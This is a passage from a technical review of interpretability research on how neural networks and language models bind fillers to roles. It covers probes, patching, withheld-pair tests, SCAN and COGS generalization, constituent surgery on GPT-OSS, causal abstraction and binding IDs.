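The constructed probes usually score close to the trained ones and tend to do badly in the same places, though in two of these rows they score lower by about ten points or more. For the GRU that reverses lists, linear probes for the first number do badly, yet the decoder reverses 99.96% of lists correctly from the fitted vectors. Apparently W can make some differences too small for a linear probe to pick up, even though the network's own decoder can still use them. A linear probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence against role–filler structure than the formula Σ f ⊗ r alone would suggest.

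### Analogies, sparse autoencoders and patching

An additive analogy predicts one vector from three others. If the terms add up, exchanging the doctor for the lawyer as subject shifts the vector by

W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject),

whatever the verb and object. The usual method estimates this shift by subtracting the vectors of two other sentences that differ in the same way. Zhang and McCoy computed it directly from the fit, and their analogies were as accurate as the usual ones or more so. In ModernBERT, the shifts for analogous pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the predicted shift. The fitted shift averages over many sentences, while a subtraction carries over the peculiarities of two.

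A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Zhang and McCoy constructed one feature for each of the 159 word–role pairs and used the probe's score f · (Mu) as its strength. They measured quality by how often a feature is stronger in a sentence with its pair than in one without it. For GPT-OSS, the figure was 99.9% for the constructed features and 97.9% for those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

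The constructed autoencoder also reconstructed GPT-OSS's vectors with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the fit it came from. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the fit predicts the vector from three words, while the autoencoder receives the vector itself and can give each feature any positive strength. Most of the variation therefore lies along directions the fit identified, but the three words, taken separately, don't determine how far each vector extends along them.

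Activation patching tests which vectors affect a model's answer by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. In Zhang and McCoy's version, the prompts begin "the linguist will see the student" or "the actor will see the student" and continue "the student will be seen by the". Copying the right vector from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "linguist". They also computed the replacement vector by adding a fitted difference between the two subjects, without taking it from a second run. They compared the effects of both methods at every layer and token position in three language models. The correlations were 0.9998 or higher, and the average difference was at most 0.0014 on a scale where 1 means that the patch fully restores the first prompt's answer. Both figures look better because many positions have little effect under either method. Still, the fitted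 difference reproduced the shift in the effective position from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may share filler vectors, because their constructed probes use the same set for subjects and objects. But none of the four derivations establishes this, since a network with 159 atomic codes could yield equally good probes, analogies, features and patches.

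## Testing role–filler pairs that the fit has not seen

A role–filler fit with enough dimensions can succeed even on a network that has a separate code for every filler–role pair. In the simplest case, each filler and each role has its own one-hot vector. Each pair then has its own column of W, which can be any vector.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues trained new fits on inputs without certain pairs, then tested them on inputs containing those pairs. The target network's own training had included those pairs throughout, so it has a vector for each test input that its decoder can use. The fit has to predict that vector from what it learned about other pairs.

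A small example shows how that is possible. Let the fitted vector for "doctor" lie halfway between those for "nurse" and "lawyer". Because the tensor product and W are both linear in the filler, the formula then requires

W(doctor ⊗ subject) = ½ W(nurse ⊗ subject) + ½ W(lawyer ⊗ subject),

and the same for every other role. The fit can learn the halfway relation from sentences with "doctor" as object and carry it over to sentences with "doctor" as subject. If the network had separate codes, the relations among its object codes would give no information about its subject codes.

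Testing an unseen pair only works if the filler vectors share dimensions. If each filler vector is one-hot, with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, "doctor" isn't a mixture of other words, and training never adjusts the column for doctor-as-subject. The fit would then fail on the new pair even if the network bound fillers to roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every dimension in use. For each dimension, they take the square root of the sum of its squared values across all filler vectors, then add up the results over all dimensions. They do the same for the role vectors. A dimension adds nothing to the filler penalty only if it is 0 for every filler, so training tends to set unneeded dimensions to 0 in all the vectors.

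The perceptrons' fits scored 100% on two withheld pairs with or without the penalty. For bottleneck Transformers that interleave lists, the penalty raised accuracy from 54% to 97%. For the full-stop vectors of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, tested with five withheld pairs per input, it raised accuracy from 0% to 86–90%. McCoy and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on one set of withheld pairs and ran the final tests on another, except for the sentences, where they reused the strength chosen for lists.

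### The 1/n! baseline

In the letter experiments, the fit never saw A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. Take the test list A T C M R F, in which A, C and F are in withheld places. Assume, generously, that a fit without systematic binding still conveys which six letters are present and where the familiar pairs go. The decoder can then write

_ T _ M R _

and has A, C and F left over for three gaps. There are three gaps for A, then two for C, then one for F, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 3! = 6 arrangements. One of them is right, so guessing succeeds 1/6 of the time. With n withheld pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 16.7% for three and 4.2% for four.

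Correctly decoding a list with a single withheld pair is therefore no evidence of binding, since only one position is left for the last letter. McCoy and colleagues call this the strong chance baseline. Under a weaker baseline, the decoder would pick any of the 26 letters at random for each gap and would fill three gaps correctly 1 time in 17,576.

### What the fits predicted

As the number of withheld pairs grew, average accuracy stayed well above the baseline for eleven of the twelve combinations of letter network and task. Some fits remained almost perfect with four withheld pairs, while others varied a lot between runs. The exception was the Transformer that interleaves lists. This is puzzling because the standard Transformers had scored 100% on the interleaving lists used to choose the penalty, which contain two other withheld pairs.

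The tests on full-stop vectors used lists of five nouns and sentences of the form "The doctor helped the lawyer, and the baker called the spy". All seven language models clearly beat the baseline at their middle layer, but some were at or below it at the first layer.

GPT-OSS beat the 50% baseline on every task except arithmetic. The table gives accuracy with two pairs withheld, measured on the inputs used to choose the penalty.

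| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code execution | 93% | 100% |
| Passive, present tense, question | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic test held out three of the nine non-zero digits at each of the three places in the expression, whereas the noun-list test held out 20 of 300 nouns at each place. The arithmetic fit may therefore have had too few digits to learn from. McCoy and colleagues note that noise can also keep a fit below the baseline even when the network binds systematically. The good arithmetic fits in the previous section don't resolve this, because separate codes would explain them equally well. It is still unclear whether GPT-OSS binds digits to their places systematically.

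### Networks whose structure is known

The test assumes that a fit can't extend to new pairs unless the network binds systematically. McCoy and colleagues checked this assumption on two types of network they had built. In one type, the encoder computed an explicit TPR. In the other, the encoder gave each letter–position pair its own random vector and represented a list as the sum of its pairs' vectors. They trained only the Transformer decoders, because training the encoders might have pushed the random vectors into a regular pattern. The decoders learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy in all ten runs of both types.

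With no pairs withheld, the fits did well on both types of network, which confirms that an ordinary fit can't distinguish them. With pairs withheld, the fits still did well on the TPR networks but failed completely on the others.

These controls are the two extremes, and a trained network may lie between them. If each pair's code had a regular part and a part specific to that pair, a fit that recovered only the regular part could pass, provided the decoder could work from that part alone. McCoy and colleagues allow for this when they write that networks may have codes for individual pairs in addition to systematic ones. The test is still more informative than the failed transfer of role probes to new noun pairs, because even a perfect TPR could produce that failure.

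### SCAN and COGS

Networks that bind fillers to roles systematically should handle new pairs. In older experiments, researchers withheld some combinations from the networks' own training, and the networks mostly failed on them.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the language of commands on which Soulos and colleagues later tested their learned roles. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. When they divided the 20,910 commands at random, the best recurrent network translated 99.8% of the new ones correctly. Even a network trained on only 4% of the commands reached about 93%. Two other divisions were systematic:

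- **Length.** The networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and had to carry out commands that need 24 to 48. The best network averaged 20.8%. Telling it the right number of actions raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.
- **A new verb.** The networks saw "jump" only by itself, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. They then had to execute commands such as "jump twice". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes their performance on both divisions as very poor.

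*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a test closer to English. Networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. For example, "hedgehog" occurs as a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and as an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Accuracy was 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kind and 16–35% on the 21 kinds of new combination. Accuracy on the new combinations varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

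Of the 21 kinds, 18 are lexical and put a familiar word into a familiar structure, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares to filling in a fixed template. The hedgehog sentence, for example, requires a new pairing of a known filler and a known role. The other three kinds are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. If roles are syntactic paths, "plate" then has a role in the test that never occurred in training. The TPR formula predicts a vector for a new pair, but not for a new role unless roles are themselves built from parts. A network that binds systematically could therefore fail on the structural kinds, but failure on the lexical kinds is harder to explain.

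Even the lexical failures have other possible causes. Kim and Linzen included only one training sentence for each such word, so a network had hardly any training on "hedgehog" in any role. The data that McCoy and colleagues used for their fits, by contrast, included each withheld filler many times in other roles. *ReCOGS* (2023) also traces part of the difficulty of COGS to incidental details of the formulas the networks must output.

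### Where models stand since 2025

Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on these tasks in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They compared fine-tuning on correct outputs with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to its whole answer.

| Test | Fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning |
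|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 12–18% | 18–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" as the new verb | 69–78% | 71–79% |
| COGS | 81–82% | 83–84% |

On longer commands, these models are barely better than the recurrent networks of 2017. Reinforcement learning doubled Llama's score in one version, but mostly by ranking correct answers first. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts per command, both versions of Llama found the right answer for about 24% of commands. The COGS scores are much higher than in 2020, but the language models had surely seen "hedgehog" used as an object before Fu and Liu trained them, so the pair wasn't new to them.

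*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) notes that Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which was trained on many small tasks, each with its own word meanings, scored over 99% on the lexical kinds and 0% on the structural ones. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports that a system that uses the operations of a formal grammar to combine phrases scored 100% on all 18 lexical kinds and succeeded on two of the three structural ones. It scored 0% on the third, which moves modified phrases from object to subject.

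Larger models have shown similar weaknesses outside language. In *COGITAO* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro and o3, both since superseded, did reasonably well on familiar transformations of coloured grids but much worse on new combinations of them. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every arithmetic puzzle with the pattern A/B + C, and all its four-number extensions, from reinforcement learning, and the models still learned to solve such puzzles. The pattern had presumably appeared in their earlier training, so it is again hard to say what was new to them.

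Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still consider language models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They wrap the model in a program, called a harness, that keeps a long text outside the model and lets the model write code and pass short pieces to copies of itself. After training on short tasks, the model improved more on tasks 2 to 64 times longer with the harness than without it. The program does the combining, so each call gives the network a familiar kind of input. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the network's own vectors extend to new combinations.

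The review *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes that networks are closer than ever to matching people at combining known parts, but still fall short. It adds that people aren't perfect at this either.

### Regular codes for familiar pairs only

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form compositional codes only for the combinations it was trained on. They illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from text. Its vectors became known for relations such as

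king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Later work questioned how well relations such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen" hold in word2vec, but this argument assumes they do. Word2vec is a lookup table in which any word can have any vector. The pattern arises because training adjusts each entry separately and, given the data, moves related words to related positions. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would have kept its initial value, and the equation would fail.

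A network's codes for the filler–role pairs in its training data could all follow the TPR formula, so a fit to some of them could predict the others. The network could still lack a suitable code for a pair outside its training data. The withheld-pair test can't detect this, because it withholds pairs from the fit but not from the network's training.

Unlike a lookup table, a real encoder computes the code for "hedgehog" as object with weights that also serve other words and roles, so a new pair will get some code, and it may be a good one. Its quality seems to depend on how varied the training data is. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small Transformer on tasks that each defined their own symbols and functions. For example, if B means blue and D means pink, "B S D = pink blue pink" defines S as third, first, third. If A means red, the answer to "A S B" is blue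 red blue. The network solved 94% of tasks with new combinations of symbols and functions. Tang and colleagues found that it first replaces the colours in the definition with the positions of their symbols, then attaches the new symbols to those positions, so it handles positions separately from the symbols that fill them. The meanings changed from task to task, so the network couldn't have got through training by memorising particular pairs. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) objects that the 2023 network of this type generalised only to new combinations of rules from its training set, and made unsystematic errors on simple ones.

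*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained image models without some combinations of visual properties, and their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the missing combinations. Performance improved when training covered more values and combinations, even with the number of images fixed. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how accurately the vector for a compound expression can be derived from the vectors for its parts, and links smaller errors to better generalisation.

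A direct test of the explanation would withhold pairs from both the network's training and the fit. One could train a network to copy lists that never begin with A, fit the formula to its vectors, and predict the vector for a list that does begin with A. One would then run the decoder on the network's own vector for that list and, separately, on the predicted vector.

| Output from the network's own vector | Output from the predicted vector | Likely reason |
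|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | The encoder extends its code to the new pair |
| wrong | correct | The encoder has a regular code only for familiar pairs |
| wrong | wrong | The decoder can't read the new pair, or the prediction is bad |
| correct | wrong | The network handles the new pair with a different code |

McCoy and colleagues' suggestion predicts the outcome in the second row. Interpreting the third row also requires comparing the two vectors. If they are nearly the same, the encoder worked and the decoder failed, perhaps because it has never had to write A first. The experiment also needs a pair that the network has seen and the fit has not, such as B in second place. If the fit cannot predict that pair, its failure on A would not be evidence about the network.

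## Editing one constituent and checking the output

A probe can find information that the target network never uses, because later layers may ignore much of what a vector contains. To find out whether the network uses certain information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers call this a causal intervention. The substitution test is also an intervention, but it replaces whole vectors and the right answer stays the same. Changing a single constituent is a stricter test, because a network that relies on the structure must then give a different answer that the experimenter can predict.

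### Removing a property from BERT

Early interventions on syntax removed information instead of changing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted from every vector the directions the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they gave the reduced vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

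Deleting directions from a vector can damage it regardless of what those directions encode, so one control deleted the same number of random directions. A second control supplied the deleted labels as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of those labels was enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted before | After removal | After random removal |
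|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's predictions, so the prediction layer didn't need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

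Dependency labels, such as subject and object, are the closest of these properties to roles, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that they matter for word prediction. The fall in accuracy to 7.1% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. BERT-base's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys most of the vector, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%. In a second version of the experiment, where the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, removing dependency labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.67%, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether the labels matter.

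Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much BERT depends on it. But they compared only six properties, so they could have missed even a fairly strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a good probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

### Changing the syntax of an ambiguous sentence

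Removing information about a noun's role can show that a network needs that information, but not that changing the role would change the network's answer. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested for such a change using sentences with two possible syntax trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

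Researchers applied a structural probe to BERT's vectors at one layer. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the vectors in small steps until the probe's output came as close as possible to one of two syntax trees for the same sentence. They passed the adjusted vectors through the remaining layers and measured the probability of a plural verb, then did the same for the other tree. The words are identical in both cases, so only the change in syntax can make the predictions differ.

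A version of BERT trained to fill in missing words appeared to use the syntax. A version trained to answer questions did not appear to use it when given sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by "Who had the telescope?". The probes had performed well on that version too, so this looks like another case where a network doesn't use information that a probe can decode. But the question-answering network might use syntax encoded in directions that the probe doesn't read. The method can also produce vectors that no sentence would produce, and a network's response to those is hard to interpret.

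### Constituent surgery

If a network's vectors follow the TPR formula, there is no need to search for the edited vector, because the formula determines it. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit as constituent surgery. To change the list Q M Z into Q M U, for example, they would compute

h(Q M Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third) ≈ h(Q M U),

where h is the target network's own vector and the other two terms come from the role–filler fit. The constant b is the same for both lists and cancels. If the equation holds, a decoder that receives the result should behave as if the input had been Q M U.

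The four-number example from the first section shows how this works. There, W turns the four possible noun–role pairs into these terms:

| Pair | Term |
|---|---|
| cat as agent | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog as agent | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| cat as patient | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| dog as patient | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

"Cats chase dogs" has the vector (1, 2, 1, 3). To change the filler of the agent role from cat to dog, subtract one term and add another:

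(1, 2, 1, 3) − (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 2, 4).

This is the vector that the formula gives for "dogs chase dogs". All four numbers have changed, although only one constituent has.

An edit can also keep both fillers and exchange their roles. This takes four terms:

(1, 2, 1, 3) − (1, 1, 0, 0) − (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (−1, 2, 3, 3).

The result is the vector for "dogs chase cats". Moving an adjective to a noun that has none takes only two terms, because it doesn't displace another word.

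A trained network's real vector differs from the fitted one by some remainder. The substitution test discards this remainder, but surgery leaves it in place. Surgery can fail on a network that passes the substitution test, because the network may still respond to any traces of the old word in the remainder.

Soulos and colleagues edited command vectors in their SCAN network. Replacing "opposite" with "around" in the vector for "jump opposite left" should change the output from two left turns and a jump to alternating turns and jumps. When a replacement would change other words' roles under their rules, they updated the terms for those words as well. They never replaced "and" or "after" because these words affect too many roles.

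They also made several edits to the same vector. In one example, five replacements turned "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" into "look right thrice after walk around right thrice", and the decoder produced the right actions after each one. Accuracy stayed high even for long chains of edits. This supports the additive formula, because errors in the fitted terms could have accumulated.

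### Edits to letter networks and GPT-OSS

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied surgery to their letter networks, making 1,000 edits in each test. Accuracy was nearly perfect for perceptrons, recurrent networks and bottleneck Transformers. They left out standard Transformers, where an edit would overwrite a letter's whole vector.

They then took the vectors that seven language models produced at the full stop after a list of five nouns or a two-clause sentence, and replaced a single noun in each vector. The separately trained decoders were almost as accurate on the edited vectors as on the originals, but this again does not show whether the language models themselves use the structure.

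GPT-OSS had to produce its own answers. Editing it takes more work because, in the best-fitting formula, each word's term appears in the vector of every token from that word onwards. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." therefore means editing five tokens' vectors in each of the 25 layers, or at least 125 vectors.

McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. These are some of the results:

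| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change one number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Exchange two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Change a letter in a list | 99% |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Code | Call the other function | 95% |
| Code | Give the function the other list | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 95.0% |
| Present tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
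| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

In an arithmetic example, replacing 3 with 8 in the input −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Replacing a letter should change only one element of the answer, but editing the function call can change all of it. Moving a relative clause is harder still because it involves many filler–role pairs, and the verb in the clause may have to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun.

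Nearly all the figures in the table are above 90.3%, so some of the other kinds of edit must have done worse. McCoy and colleagues take the shortfall to mean that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic. An imperfect fit would also lower the score, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the average alone.

### One token or all of them

To test whether the traces a word leaves in other tokens' vectors matter, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiments but edited only the word's own vectors. Changing the filler generally worked almost as well as before, but changing the role worked much less well.

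GPT-OSS thus seems to look up a word's identity mainly at the word itself, while information about its place in the structure is spread over several tokens. A successful role edit therefore proves more than a successful word edit. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" throughout the token's own vectors is much like giving the model another word to read, so success is not surprising. But an edit that moves "polite" from the object to the subject has to override the text, where the token is still next to the object.

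The roles that the edits change in GPT-OSS must have emerged in training, because the model's designers did not add a position code to its residual stream. GPT-OSS uses position only to compute how strongly tokens attend to each other. In the original Transformer, which adds a vector for each position to its input, a role edit might simply alter that position code.

### Grammar or word order

Roles based purely on word order had also fitted GPT-OSS fairly well, so the edits might be moving words to new places in a sequence, with grammar playing no part. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

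- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the edit moves "popular" from fifth place to eighth, so that it describes the librarian. But the grammatical changes differ. In the first sentence, "popular" moves out of a phrase attached to the subject and into the object itself. In the second, it moves out of the object itself and into a phrase attached to the object.

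They then applied the edit computed for the first sentence to the second, and vice versa. If only word order mattered, the swapped edits should work just as well. The table gives the range of accuracies for sentences with prepositional phrases, as above, and for sentences with relative clauses.

| Task and structure | Matching edit | Exchanged edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
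| Present tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passive, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Present tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

The exchanged edits almost always failed with prepositional phrases, so word order alone can't explain the results. They sometimes succeeded with relative clauses, mostly when the adjective moved earlier. The fitted roles for sentences with relative clauses probably share some information about position.

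### Patching, steering and learned subspaces

Activation patching takes its edit from a run on another input, and steering adds a vector that represents some property, often an average over inputs that have it. Both depend on particular examples, so an edit may also carry over other differences between those examples. Constituent surgery instead computes its edit from a formula fitted to the whole space of vectors. The edits to OthelloGPT's board also used terms computed from a formula, but that formula came from a probe.

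Patching can be limited to a subspace, a set of directions within the vector. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines it, subspace patching replaces the part of the vector that lies in the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

where h′ is the vector from the other run. The difficulty is to find the right direction.

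Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part of a network's vector to edit. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that the network might be following. For the question "Who is chasing?", the algorithm could have a variable for the agent. If we run it on "cats chase dogs" but copy in the agent from "birds chase mice", it outputs "birds". To find a part of the network's vector that behaves like this variable, the search rotates the vectors from both runs, copies a few coordinates from the "birds" run into the "cats" run, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network also outputs "birds". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

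The theory behind this method is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for research on how neural networks work internally. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if there is a map between their states under which changes to the algorithm's variables match changes to the network. Constituent surgery tests whether a network implements an algorithm whose variables are roles and whose values are fillers.

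McCoy and colleagues point out that distributed alignment search trains its subspace to make the interventions succeed, whereas a role–filler fit is trained only to reproduce vectors, without using the network's answers. A successful edit therefore confirms a prediction that the fit wasn't trained to make.

### Edits that open an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that a patch can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Suppose that a network's vector contains three numbers:

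- The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- The third is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and later layers use it.

Let the network answer "cats" if the third number plus twice the second is positive, and "dogs" if it is negative. The vector for cats is (1, 0, 1) and the vector for dogs is (−1, 0, −1). Now patch from dogs into cats along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The formula above gives

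(1, 0, 1) + (−1, −1, 0) = (0, −1, 1).

The score is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the network answers "dogs". The third number, which the network normally uses, hasn't changed. Instead, the patch changed a part of the input to the score that the network normally ignores, and this activated an otherwise dormant pathway. The new answer therefore makes it look, wrongly, as if the patch had found where the network stores the animal.

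Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even explanations most people would accept can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions observed in practice resulted from how the critics had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The example above still shows that getting the right answer after a patch doesn't prove the explanation is correct. The risk is greatest when a method chooses a direction for its effect on the output, as in distributed alignment search and the steering edits in the J-space study.

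Constituent surgery largely avoids this risk. A fit to the vectors in the example would learn that changing cats to dogs adds (−2, 0, −2). The second number never varies in the data, so the fit leaves it unchanged, and the edited vector is exactly the one the network produces for dogs. In general, edits from a fit trained only on naturally occurring vectors tend to produce other naturally occurring vectors.

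Editing does not fully solve the problem. A fitted term may include differences that the network ignores, like the first number here, so a successful edit doesn't show that every part of the term matters. The formula is also only approximate for language models, and an edited vector might lie some distance from any natural one. When an edit changes a filler, one can check it by running the network on the sentence that the edit is meant to imitate and comparing the resulting vectors with the edited ones. The surgery experiments use matching outputs as their criterion, which is weaker evidence than matching vectors.

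### Maps that match any network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if non-linear maps are allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs give different vectors. A flexible enough map can then do the algorithm's computation in place of the network. It identifies the input from its vector, computes the algorithm's answer, and produces a new vector that makes the network give that answer.

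Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either.

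Requiring the map to be linear prevents this result, but the method may then miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests a partial answer, since the complexity a map needs reflects something about the network.

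The TPR formula is much more restrictive than such a map. It requires equations between the network's own vectors, like the earlier one with "I see now", and these may not hold for a given network. Surgery also cannot learn to push an untrained network towards correct answers, because the fit doesn't use any answers. The random models that passed the test with non-linear maps would therefore fail this one.

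The experimenter chooses the roles, and the parser that assigns them can be arbitrarily non-linear. Suppose each role named the whole list, such as "first letter of Q M Z". Every list would then have its own roles, and the formula could give each list any vector. This scheme would fail on new lists, because their roles would never have occurred in training. The parsers for GPT-OSS do part of the computation, but they are far from this extreme, and their roles carry over to new inputs.

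Surgery also doesn't show whether binding is systematic, since it would work just as well on a network that adds up atomic codes. A stricter experiment would combine surgery with the test on unseen pairs. One would withhold "doctor" as subject from the fit, compute the missing term from "doctor" in other roles and other words as subject, and insert it into GPT-OSS's vectors. If GPT-OSS then answered as if the doctor were the subject, the result would show both that the term follows the regular pattern and that the model uses it.

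## How language models bind entities to attributes in context

The edits in the previous section changed the parts of a single input. A text can also state several facts of the same form, which a model has to keep apart:

Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?

Researchers call the people entities and the cities attributes. The model can't have learned in training that Bob lives in Rome, because that fact was made up for the text, so the connection must lie in the vectors the model computes while reading. Grammatical roles don't show which person goes with which city, since Alice and Bob are both subjects of "lives". A code with only such roles would record two residents and two cities but not who lives where, which is the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn found in features like John-subject.

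### The binding-ID hypothesis

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models use binding IDs, abstract tags that mark which items belong together. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, Alice and Paris get one tag, and Bob and Rome get another. The vector for "Rome" contains both the city and its tag. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. The tags don't depend on the words, so the second pair in a text gets the same tag whether it is Bob and Rome or Dave and Oslo.

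The main task used countries, as in "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". To answer "Bangkok", the model had to find the right country and recall its capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, a language model from 2023. The examples below name cities directly to keep them short.

### Swapping and moving the stored vectors

If the hypothesis is right, the vectors at an attribute's token contain only two things that affect the answer, the attribute and its tag. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. To test it, the experimenter also runs the model on a second text, "Carol lives in Madrid. Dave lives in Oslo." The experimenter then replaces the vectors for "Rome" in the first text with those for "Oslo" at every layer, leaving all other vectors unchanged. Each city is in the second pair of its text, so they have the same tag, and the model should now answer that Bob lives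 in Oslo.

The swaps had the predicted effects. When both the entity and the attribute were swapped, the model answered a question about the new entity with the new attribute, but gave all the attributes roughly equal probability when asked about the old entity. If "Oslo" had carried only a reference to Dave, the model would no longer have linked Bob to a city after the first swap.

A model could also pair an entity with an attribute only because they are close together in the text. Like GPT-OSS, the tested models use position only to compute attention, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a stored vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. They gradually shifted the positions of the two entities until they had swapped places, then did the same with the attributes.

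The answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if position determined the pairs. Attributes moved later in the text became somewhat more probable, whichever entity the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general preference for later items, and their accuracy scores correct for it.

Tags could be independent of position and still depend on order. A model could count the pairs as it reads and store the count in each vector, and that count would stay the same wherever the experimenter moved the vector.

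### Exchanging the tags

The next hypothesis is that a model attaches a tag by addition. The vector for attribute a in pair k would then be

f(a) + t_k,

where f(a) represents the attribute and t_k is the tag. Entities would have their own tag vectors, s_k. The two tags of a pair need not be equal as long as later layers can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference t₂ − t₁ from 500 samples by subtracting the average vector of first attributes from the average vector of second attributes, which works because the cities average out. They then added the difference to the first attribute's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the cities. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

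| Edit | Question about the first entity | Question about the second entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
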